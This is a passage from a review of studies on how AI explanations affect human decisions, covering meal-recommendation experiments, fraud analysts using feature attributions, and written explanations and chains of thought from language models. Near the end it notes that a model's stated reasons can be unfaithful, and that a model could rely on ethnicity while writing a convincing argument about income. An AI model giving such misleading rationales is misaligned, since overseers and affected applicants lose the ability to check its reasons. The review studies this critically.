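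The paper has no direct evidence for this account of the actual task. It reports effort ratings only for the proxy task, and the researchers did not record what people looked at. One result from the proxy task is consistent with the account. Participants called wrong examples and wrong ingredients appropriate about equally often (47% and 50%), so similar meals were not clearly better at exposing errors when everyone was supposed to study the explanations. But people still accepted about half of the wrong explanations, so attention alone was not enough to catch the errors.

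The student drop-out experiment in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* gives more direct evidence that people skip explanations when making decisions. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one of the explanations, and 87% of the participants who saw that explanation missed the instruction. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. But they spent nearly twice as long when the AI disagreed with their first answer, and in the case with the hidden instruction it had agreed with everyone.

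Making people think harder should reduce over-reliance if inattention causes it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people, who had to find and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a meal. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds or give their own answer.

When the AI overlooked the right ingredient, people found it only 8% of the time if they had seen the AI's suggestion immediately, 27% of the time with the more demanding designs, and 49% of the time without any AI. People who trusted the AI more also did worse when it was wrong, which supports the earlier warning about trust ratings. But every version with the AI included an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether people thought harder about the explanation or about the meal.

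### When people think aloud

For the 2020 paper, the researchers also watched 11 people, mostly graduate students, do the actual task in person while thinking aloud. Their opinions resembled those from the proxy task. Eight preferred the similar meals, nine said they trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand. One participant took the photographs as a sign that the AI "had data backing it up."

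Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking, like the proxy task, made people pay more attention to the explanations. The difference from the online experiment is unlikely to be due to chance. If 37% of people preferred similar meals, as online, a group of 11 would include at least eight of them only about 2% of the time. But graduate students in a lab may have different preferences from online workers. To find out whether talking was the cause, the researchers would have needed a second group of similar people who worked silently.

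Psychologists have generally found that thinking aloud does not change people's accuracy, but that having to explain their thoughts can improve it. *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023) found that people who thought aloud did no worse than a control group on a test of whether people reflect before answering. However, that test had no AI explanations for people to ignore, and thinking aloud could change people's preferences without changing their scores.

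Thinking aloud does not reliably prevent over-reliance either. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they used an AI to judge either a person's income or profession. When the AI was wrong, people who saw feature attribution were less accurate than they had been on their own. Some gave up a correct first judgement because they were unsure of it and could find nothing wrong with the explanation.

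Participants who thought aloud often said that similar meals made errors easier to identify, yet they agreed with more of the AI's wrong recommendations when they saw similar meals. The online result was the opposite, and the paper does not explain the difference.

If talking changes which explanation people prefer, a team that chooses between mock-ups by watching a few people talk through them may pick one that ordinary users like less. Such a team should have some participants work silently, and could ask them about their reasoning afterwards.

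### Weaknesses in the comparison

The two online experiments differed in several ways besides whether people had to study the explanations. Only in the proxy task did participants see the true fat content, which let them compare the AI's reasoning with the right answer. In the actual task, the explanations also included the AI's recommendation. The researchers asked about trust after every 12 meals in the proxy task and after every four in the actual task. They also recruited the two samples separately and paid participants $2 in one and $5 in the other. Any of these differences could have contributed to the reversal.

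The trust measure was a single statement, which is more prone to random error than a full questionnaire. Random error is unlikely to have produced such a clear reversal, but one statement can't show whether people's trust rose or their wariness fell.

Because each person saw both types of explanation, people who give high ratings to everything did not distort the comparison. However, a person's experience with one type can affect how they rate the other, and users of a real product would usually see only one. Each person also saw only three wrong recommendations with each type, so across 65 people, the gap between 63% and 48% amounts to about 29 of the 195 answers for each type.

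The evidence that explanations raised accuracy from 68% to 74% is weaker than it looks. Only 19 people saw recommendations without explanations, and the researchers analysed the 2,016 answers from 84 people as if they were independent. Answers from the same person tend to be alike, which increases the variance of a group's average by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of answers per person and r is the correlation between them. With 24 answers each and a correlation of only 0.02, the variance would be 46% larger, and the reported p-value of .02 would rise to about .06. The comparison between similar meals and ingredient lists avoids this problem because the researchers analysed it by person.

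The study also covers only one topic and two types of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues call the similar meals inductive, because people infer a pattern from examples, and the ingredient lists deductive, because people apply general knowledge to a case. But the similar meals were shown as pictures and the ingredients as words, so people may have caught more errors with similar meals just because comparing a photograph with other photographs is quicker than comparing it with a list.

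Later evidence on examples is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that people who saw two similar cases, with the AI's predictions and the true outcomes, were about 71% accurate on both of the study's tasks, compared with about 60% for people working alone and 62.5% for the AI. When the AI had been wrong about both similar cases, people noticed and became more willing to overrule it. Preferences again predicted performance poorly, since 7 of the 11 people who preferred feature attribution did better with examples.

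In an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, examples did not improve decisions more than feature attribution did. Chen and colleagues suggest this was because Wang and Yin chose only examples the model had got right, which gave people no warning that the model might be unreliable. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* warns that high-quality examples can also mislead people into accepting wrong advice.

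Even the actual task did not closely resemble a real decision. People judged 24 unrelated meals in about ten minutes, with nothing to lose from a wrong answer. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues had 47 people identify professions from 50 short biographies with an AI's help. Over the series, participants generally spent less time on each biography and accepted more of the AI's wrong answers. Splitting the work into short sessions did not clearly help, so the cause may have been tiredness or growing trust in the AI. Someone deciding what to have for dinner would judge one meal at a time and might look at the explanation more carefully.

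Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and report that the main results were again significant, but they give no figures. A repeat by independent researchers would be more convincing. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) reports that fewer than one in ten of the papers Collins has read in this field have openly available data. Collins also argues that many experiments are too expensive for others to repeat because they depend on specially built software.

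### What comprehension tests are still good for

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) overstates the meal study's findings when it cites them as evidence that forward simulation did not predict whether explanations would help people with a real task. The study tested only two types of explanation, so it provides a single comparison. The types were equal on forward simulation and nearly equal on overall accuracy in the actual task, at about 74% and 73%. Forward simulation failed to predict only the difference between the types when the AI was wrong. And because different people did the two tasks, the study can't show whether those who understood the AI better also made better decisions.

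The prediction task was also a weak test of comprehension. Participants could see the true fat content, so anyone who assumed the AI was always right would have predicted 75% of its answers correctly, but participants averaged only 64%. A better test might have asked which foods the AI had misidentified, since people needed to know this to catch its errors.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) accepts that success on a proxy task may not carry over to decisions, but calls the ability to predict the AI a "minimal requirement" for an explanation. It used a task in which people had no background knowledge that could raise their scores. A test like this can identify confusing explanations before a team pays for a larger experiment. But a low score should not automatically rule an explanation out. Someone who sees bacon listed for a plate of beets can reject the AI's answer without being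 able to predict what it will say about the next meal.

Rong and colleagues call for proxy tasks with a verified connection to actual tasks. Buçinca and colleagues want researchers to find out why results on the two kinds of task differ, so that cheaper tests might eventually predict real outcomes. To verify such a connection, researchers would have to test many types of explanation on both tasks and check whether those that do well on one also do well on the other.

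## Fraud analysts reviewing real transactions

Most of the experiments so far recruited online workers with no expertise and little at stake. Two experiments with fraud analysts tested explanations on professionals doing their usual work, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call application-grounded evaluation. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) reports the first, run by Jesus, Bento and colleagues, most of whom worked at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024) reports the second, in which Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues kept the same three analysts and online retailer but made the design closer to the analysts' real job.

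The retailer's model scores every purchase for fraud risk. The system automatically approves the 82% of purchases with low scores and declines the 3% with high scores. Analysts review most of the rest, so they mainly see cases the model is unsure about. For each case, they can look up the addresses, items, buyer's device and history of the card or account.

### What the analysts saw

Both experiments had three stages. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that an earlier trial with five anaesthetists left out the middle stage and compared predictions with explanations only to the doctors' unaided judgement.

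The explanations were feature attributions from three methods: LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP) and TreeInterpreter. The last two work only on models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six facts that most affected the score, in red if they suggested fraud and green if they suggested a legitimate purchase. All three methods used the same layout, so the analysts could respond only to differences in content.

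### The 2021 experiment

Jesus and colleagues used 1,300 past transactions with known outcomes, sampled so that about half were frauds. They divided the transactions in each condition among the three analysts.

| Condition | Transactions | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Good sales blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
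| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

The score made the analysts 15 seconds faster but 11 percentage points less accurate. The drop in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08, which was significant at the 0.1 threshold Jesus and colleagues had set. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but this difference was not significant.

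The drop in accuracy is partly due to the sampling. The published rates imply 92 frauds among the 200 transactions in the data-only condition, but 104 among 196 in the condition with the score. The analysts approved most transactions, so they were more accurate on a sample with fewer frauds. If half of the transactions in both conditions had been frauds, the same rates would have given accuracies of 60.1% and 52.7%, a gap of 7 points instead of 11.

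### Bringing the test closer to the job

| | 2021 experiment | 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frauds | About 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Cost of errors | All errors counted equally | Depends on the type of error and the value of the sale |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Time | Time to decide | Time to decide, plus ten minutes for each escalation |
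| Explanations | Three methods | The same three and two placebos |
| Transactions per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Survey questions | Only after explanations | In every condition |
| Interviews | None | All three analysts |

One placebo listed features picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of the buyer's internet address. Across the seven conditions, the analysts reviewed 3,500 transactions, none of which they had seen in 2021.

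### Counting errors in dollars

Some mistakes cost a retailer more money than others, so Amarasinghe and colleagues measured "percent dollar regret", the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

When an analyst blocks a good sale, the customer may pay another way. The researchers assumed a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer, whose future purchases would be worth three times the current one. The expected cost is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the value of the sale. They set the cost of approving a fraud at three times its value, because the retailer has to refund the cardholder, loses the goods, pays a surcharge, and risks attracting more fraud and penalties from card processors. The formula is then

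regret = (0.8 × value of good sales blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) ÷ (4 × value of all good sales).

The 4 in the denominator is the current sale plus the expected future purchases.

Suppose analysts review 100 purchases of $100 each, of which 15 are frauds. Perfect decisions would be worth 4 × $8,500 = $34,000.

| | Score only | Score and explanation | Approve everything |
|---|---|---|---|
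| Frauds approved | 7 | 10 | 15 |
| Good sales blocked | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 81% | 84% | 85% |
| Cost of errors | $3,060 | $3,480 | $4,500 |
| Regret | 9.0% | 10.2% | 13.2% |

The explanation raises accuracy by three points in this example but costs the retailer $420, because the analysts let through three more frauds. Approving everything is the most accurate policy and the most expensive. The real results have the same problem. With 15% fraud, approving everything would have been about 85% accurate, and the analysts did not reach that in any condition of the 2024 experiment.

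Regret also depends on the value of each sale. If one of the seven frauds approved in the score-only condition had been worth $1,000 instead of $100, regret would have risen from 9.0% to 16.9% with no change in accuracy.

The researchers estimated the costs from the retailer's data and from conversations with the analysts after the experiment. They report that their findings held when they varied these estimates. Regret does not include the analysts' time. The researchers assumed that senior analysts always decide correctly, so an analyst who escalated every purchase would have zero regret but would use more than ten minutes of staff time on each one.

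### The 2024 results

| Condition | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
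| Random placebo | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| Irrelevant placebo | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

This time the score made the analysts significantly more accurate as well as faster. Regret hardly changed, because the analysts blocked fewer legitimate sales but caught no more frauds.

Adding explanations to the score did not significantly improve any measure of correctness. The analysts' accuracy and regret were both highest with LIME, the same pattern as in the worked example, but neither differed significantly from its level with the score alone. The analysts were significantly slower with TreeSHAP (by 16 seconds) and TreeInterpreter (by 14 seconds). Their decisions were about as good with the placebos as with the real explanations.

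The average times depend heavily on the ten-minute penalty for each escalation. In the data-only condition, analysts escalated 5.9% of transactions, which added about 35 seconds to the average. With the score, they escalated 2.2%, which added 13 seconds. Without the penalty, the averages would be about 44 and 38 seconds, so fewer escalations account for roughly 22 of the 28 seconds saved with the score. By the same calculation, escalations account for 6 of the 16 extra seconds with TreeSHAP, and the analysts' own reviewing accounts for the other 10.

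All three analysts went through the stages in the same order, so practice could explain some of the speed they gained between the first stage and the second. They then slowed down when explanations appeared, which practice can't easily explain, since by then they had more of it. The order also makes it hard to compare the explanations with one another, because TreeSHAP came first and the placebos last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that by the end the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations.

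### How far the two experiments disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusion "drastically different" from the earlier one. They say that Jesus and colleagues had attributed a significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that this gain was not significant. Neither experiment established that explanations made the analysts' decisions more accurate than seeing the score alone did. The results differ more clearly on the effect of the score, which appeared to lower accuracy in 2021 and raised it in 2024.

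The share of frauds in the sample can change which condition looks best. In the 2021 experiment, which used a balanced sample, the analysts were most accurate with data only. With the same error rates and 15% fraud, their accuracy would be 77% with data only and between 78% and 81% with explanations. Someone using the balanced sample to predict how the analysts would do at work could therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion.

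Sampling does not fully explain the difference between the two experiments. Applying the 2024 error rates to a sample with 50% fraud gives an accuracy of 69% with the score and 64% or 65% with explanations, so explanations still show no gain. The researchers changed several parts of the design at once, and nobody can tell from the two experiments which change mattered most or how much of the difference was chance.

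### What the analysts said

In 2021, the analysts rated three statements after each explanation, including "The explanation helped me decide faster." They gave TreeInterpreter the most positive ratings, although their accuracy was slightly lower with it than with the other two methods. They rated LIME significantly lower on the statement about deciding faster. LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 features and listed the same one in 90% of cases. Jesus and colleagues think this may be why the analysts liked it least.

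Those questions could only compare explanations with each other. In 2024, the analysts answered the same two questions in every condition, about how confident they were in the decision and whether they had enough information. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with data only and 24% with the score, and explanations added more than 10 percentage points to the 24%. The ratings of information rose similarly. A survey alone would have favoured the explanations, even though they slowed the analysts down and did not reduce regret.

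Growing familiarity with the task could explain part of the increase. But the analysts were significantly less confident with the placebos, which they saw last. They also rated their information lower with placebos than with data only, although the placebos came with the same data plus the score. These experts could evidently recognise an uninformative explanation, whereas people in the Social Security experiment were about equally satisfied with real explanations and placebos. The analysts' low opinion of the placebos did not lead them to escalate more cases.

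Professionals in other fields have shown the same mismatch. Participants in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) welcomed explanations of an AI's advice, but accepted about as much of the advice with explanations as without them. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the explanation instead of the shift plan they were meant to judge. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026), 16 clinicians were more confident and reported a lower mental workload with an AI that explained its risk predictions, but their accuracy was comparable to the baseline.

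The interviews were more useful than the ratings for improving the design. The analysts wanted to know how the highlighted facts related to past decisions. They suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen so that relevant information would be easier to find. They also pointed out that in their real job they learn from feedback on their decisions, which the experiment did not give them.

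### The price of realism

There were only three analysts, too few to split into a separate group for each condition, so the researchers randomly assigned transactions to conditions. The results on speed held up in a statistical model that allowed for differences between the analysts, but the model cannot show how a fourth analyst would respond. Amarasinghe and colleagues say these were all the analysts available for this work. The results are therefore relevant to this team, but not necessarily to another one.

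*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) describes a design that would have removed the problem of order. Researchers randomly assign a condition to each task, so an analyst might see one purchase with an explanation and the next without. But analysts could apply what they learned from an explanation to later cases that had none.

Using the real rate of fraud also reduced the experiment's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect. A sample of 500 transactions with 15% fraud contains about 75 frauds, while the samples of 300 in the 2021 experiment contained about 150. The 2024 experiment was therefore larger but provided less evidence about how well the analysts caught fraud with each explanation. With 75 frauds per condition, the real difference in the share caught must be about 23 percentage points for an experiment to have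 an 80% chance of detecting it.

The analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score and only 38% to 41% with explanations. The drop could be due to chance, but a real drop would be expensive for the retailer. Dollar regret is even harder to measure precisely, since a few expensive frauds can make up most of the total.

A researcher could include extra frauds and then weight the results to match the real rate. This would give more precise estimates, but analysts who noticed that fraud had become common might start declining more purchases.

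Confidentiality makes the work hard to check or repeat. The researchers did not name the retailer, and Jesus and colleagues obscured the details in the sample explanation they published. A bank with a different model, different costs and more experienced staff would have to run its own test.

### Field evaluations since 2025

Even the 2024 experiment replayed old transactions, so the analysts' decisions had no effect on the retailer's income. Field experiments test people as they do an organisation's actual work, but *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) says that field experiments on automated decision systems are still at an early stage and that few are of high quality.

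An informative recent example comes from MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects that address social problems. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated 48 entries to a 2024 competition on health equity. Some worked without AI, some saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or fail the entry, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons for it. The researchers compared their decisions with those of an independent expert panel.

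*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that recommendations alone improved the screeners' decisions. Adding reasons made people follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions. They were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, and so turned down more entries that the panel would have advanced. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), the researchers' own earlier account, found that both groups with AI did better than people working alone. It is therefore less certain that written reasons cancel the benefit than that they make people more compliant.

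The experiment had far more participants than the fraud studies, but it still measured a panel's opinion, not whether the projects later succeeded. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that its AI tool halved screening time in 2025, when more than 2,900 applications arrived, without reducing quality. These results matter directly to the organisation, but they measure the benefit of the whole tool, not of the explanations.

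Other field experiments suggest that organisations might gain more from different kinds of help. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes one in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. In *Can Providing Algorithmic Performance Information Facilitate Humans’ Inventory Ordering Behaviors?*, managers ordered stock better after seeing how well the algorithm had performed, and information about its poor performance helped most.

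## Written explanations from language models

The reasons GPT-4 gave the MIT Solve screeners are a newer kind of explanation. A language model, an AI system that generates text, can explain almost any output in clear and confident prose. Its writing is just as fluent when the output is wrong, so its explanations might persuade people without helping them judge whether the output is right. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested this, some with a language model explaining another AI's output and others with one explaining its own answers.

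### Explaining another model

A chatbot seems well suited to explaining a prediction model, because people can ask it about whatever confuses them. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot helps people find a model's faults. Participants estimated how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, with help from a model that adds up separate contributions from facts such as the temperature and the time of day. A graph showed each contribution. The researchers had trained the model on too little data, so it made systematic mistakes, such as predicting higher demand in strong winds.

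All 42 participants had jobs that involved making decisions. One group could question a chatbot about the graphs, and the other could consult a fixed list of written questions and answers. Both groups practised on 16 cases, with feedback on their own accuracy and the model's. They then made predictions for new cases without the chatbot or the list, and took two multiple-choice tests, one on how the model behaved and one on where it was most wrong, for example at which temperatures.

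| | Chatbot | Written list | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error (rentals) | 101 | 98 | 121 (model alone) |
| Correct answers about the model's behaviour | 50% | 47% | 20% (chance) |
| Correct answers about its errors | 34% | 31% | 17% (chance) |

None of the differences between the groups was significant, but the study was small. The reported test statistic for prediction error is compatible with anything from an advantage of about 10 rentals for the chatbot to an advantage of about 15 for the written list. That range is too wide to justify Kruschel and colleagues' expectation that a much larger sample would not change the result substantially.

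Both groups beat the model, but this doesn't show that the chatbot or the list helped, because no group worked without assistance. The researchers had also chosen half of the practice cases from ranges where the model was especially inaccurate, and the new cases were similar. Anyone with a sense of when people cycle could therefore have improved on its predictions. The comprehension tests depended more on knowing this model. Participants took them after losing access to the chatbot and the list, so they could not look up the answers.

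The researchers also surveyed participants about trust, satisfaction and mental effort but left those results for a later paper, so it is not yet known whether people preferred the chatbot despite getting no measurable help from it.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) measured people's impressions but did not test their understanding or decisions. They showed 128 people seven charts that explained AI predictions, on subjects from credit risk to faulty circuit boards. Each person saw every chart once by itself and once with a text that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote from the chart and some background on the task. With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both increases were highly statistically significant.

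These ratings don't show whether participants understood the charts better or only felt that they did, because the study didn't test their understanding with questions that had right answers. Participants also made no decisions, so the study can't show whether they would have relied on the predictions more or noticed a wrong one. Nearly all of the rise in trust was associated with the rise in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that this fits both real learning and an illusion of understanding.

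The texts may also have raised trust by advertising the AI. The researchers told the language model to end by describing how the explanation helps users, including any known improvements in accuracy. The text about circuit boards said that heatmaps had raised the share of defects inspectors found from 82% to 93%. The circuit board chart had the largest gain in perceived understanding and one of the largest in trust. Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with the added text, and the difference was not significant. They may have skimmed the text, or it may have saved them time working out the chart.

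Truss and colleagues recommend adding comprehension checks, error-detection tasks and measures of reliance. An earlier experiment by Martens and colleagues shows why these can't replace one another. Stories written from SHAP values greatly improved people's tested understanding of a model but did not change how often they agreed with it, according to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026).

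### Explaining its own answers

Marusich and colleagues tested persuasion directly by varying how persuasively a language model explained its own predictions. They asked 320 people to judge whether someone earned more than a certain income, or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The text appeared gradually, as in a chatbot, to discourage people from skipping it.

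The researchers preregistered the prediction that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. Explanations did make people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, but accuracy did not change significantly. GPT-4o was right in roughly 67% to 76% of the cases from which the researchers drew the tests, so extra agreement with its correct predictions could offset extra agreement with its mistakes. Unplanned analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

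*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of an explanation for it. In the study, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the picture that completes a pattern. They answered each puzzle first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a text by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap from another model.

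| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (out of 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve accuracy further. Measuring only accuracy would have missed the explanation's effect, and anyone who measured only confidence would have mistaken that effect for an improvement. The rise in confidence matters because it can change later behaviour. In the same study, each additional point of confidence in a first answer was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer when the two differed.

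Explanations do not always have this effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 both without an explanation and with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and 5.70 with an explanation of its verdict.

In the second and third experiments, separate groups of 20 students received different kinds of help. One experiment used the visual puzzles, and the other used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test. In both, the AI was right on six of the ten questions. Cohen and colleagues counted a recovery when the AI was wrong but the student chose the right answer.

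| | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visual puzzles** | | | |
| Text by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| **LSAT questions** | | | |
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Text by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Text by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
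| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, the group with written explanations corrected 13 of the AI's 80 wrong answers, while the group with probabilities corrected 30. But the group with explanations also agreed with ten more of the AI's 120 correct answers, which offset most of the difference in overall accuracy.

The gap between the recovery rates of 16.2% and 37.5% is uncertain. Recovery did not differ significantly across the four groups with AI help (p = .055), and the researchers had not calculated in advance how many participants they would need. The groups with these two rates also saw answers from different AI models, so one model's mistakes may have been easier to notice. Recovery also depends on skill at the puzzles, because a student who rejected the AI's answer but chose another wrong one did not count as recovering, and students working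 alone solved only 24.6% of the puzzles.

The paper's claims changed along with its statistics. The abstract of an earlier version, titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, claimed that fluent explanations "systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI". According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the researchers posted a revision on 18 August 2026 that dropped the word "persuasion" and reported the difference in recovery as not significant. The revised paper argues that the best kind of help depends on the task.

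The LSAT results are the main reason to accept that argument. Students who saw a language model's explanation were more accurate than every other group, and were the only group to beat the AI's 60% accuracy. They followed the AI's correct answers more often and recovered from more of its mistakes. The evidence on recovery is slightly weaker, because the paper reports the same test statistic for recovery and overall accuracy, probably through a copying error.

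An LSAT question is a written argument, so a reader can check each claim in the explanation against the passage, whereas with a visual puzzle the reader has to translate the words into shapes. Cohen and colleagues consider this a likely reason for the difference, but they also used a newer language model for the LSAT questions, and its explanations may have been better.

In both experiments, the most accurate group also gave the highest average ratings for trust, understanding and clarity. This was the group shown probabilities in the puzzle experiment and the group shown the language model's text in the LSAT experiment. The differences in trust were not significant, however.

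### Checking written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before giving an answer, a method called chain of thought. If people can find a mistake in these steps, they can reject the answer without solving the whole problem. Researchers can test whether people find such mistakes by planting errors in some solutions and leaving others correct. They need the correct solutions to measure how often people report errors that aren't there, because a person who called every solution faulty would catch every planted error.

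Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats with 50 participants recruited at a university. GPT-5 had solved problems in arithmetic, logic and factual reasoning. In one format it simply worked step by step. In another, called Plan-and-Solve, it wrote a plan and then carried it out. In a third, called Least-to-Most, it split the problem into smaller questions. These were the three most popular formats:

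| | Step by step | Plan-and-Solve | Least-to-Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who preferred it overall | 22% | 26% | 22% |
| Correct solutions called faulty (false alarms) | 7.7% | 19.2% | 20.8% |
| Planted errors located | 95.5% | 57.1% | 90.5% |
| Willingness to rely on it (out of 5) | 4.04 | 3.88 | 3.52 |

Plan-and-Solve, the most popular format, had a false-alarm rate of 19.2%, compared with 7.7% for plain steps. But it won the vote by only 13 people to 11, and the false-alarm rates are based on very few judgments, because each participant judged each format once in this part of the study and only some of those solutions were correct. The rates would correspond to five and two false alarms out of 26, and chance could easily produce a difference of three.

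The gap in locating errors is larger and harder to dismiss. But Least-to-Most was also popular, and people located 90.5% of its errors. Participants were most willing to rely on plain steps, the format with which they performed best. Lim and colleagues are right that preference is a poor substitute for testing error detection, but their results do not show that people generally prefer formats that help them less.

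Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, found evidence in favour of more elaborate displays. They gave 125 undergraduates solutions to school mathematics problems in one of four formats. One was ordinary text. The other three let students move through the solution one step at a time, as highlighted text, as lines of simple code or as a diagram with arrows between the quantities. Each student judged ten solutions and named the faulty step in any that seemed wrong.

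| | Judged correctly | Faulty step located | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Students judged solutions and located errors significantly better with each of the three interactive formats than with ordinary text. The differences in time were not significant. Students also rated the interactive formats higher, so here their preferences agreed with their performance.

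However, nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than the average in any group. The first column therefore can't show whether the displays made students more discerning or only more suspicious. Locating the faulty step is a much better measure, because the solutions had four to seven steps and general suspicion would not reveal which one was wrong. But each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms, which a real user would face often if the AI were usually right.

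The two studies may disagree about structure because they changed different things. Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve each problem separately for each format, so the length, wording and steps varied. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and changed how they displayed it. Their three interactive displays also included colour-coded quantities and a summary of the problem, which could have helped students even without the interactive controls.

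### When the reasons have to match the computation

A language model's stated reasons may not be the ones that determined its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches the computation that produced the output. Lim and colleagues cite earlier evidence that chains of thought can be unfaithful, and say they do not treat the written steps as a record of the model's computation.

Testing whether readers can find errors in a written solution does not require the text to be a faithful record of how the model reached its answer, because a reader can catch a multiplication mistake either way. Both studies of written reasoning used planted errors, so the faulty steps could not have been a faithful account of how the model solved the problem. The experiments show how well people can check a text, but not whether a model that produced an error-free text reasoned properly.

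The right answers in a comprehension test depend on what the model actually does. In the bicycle study, the researchers took the correct answers from the model's real contributions and errors. A chatbot that gave a plausible but false account of how wind affected the predictions should therefore have led people to wrong answers. When a language model explains a chart, as in the study by Truss and colleagues, the chart may misrepresent the model being explained, and the text may also describe the chart incorrectly.

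When an explanation is meant to help someone make a decision, it can be enough that its reasons are true and relevant to the case. A student answering an LSAT question benefits from a sound argument whether or not the AI used it to reach its answer. But a bank checking that an AI ignored an applicant's ethnicity needs a faithful explanation, one that gives the reasons the AI actually used, because a model could use ethnicity and then write a convincing argument about income.

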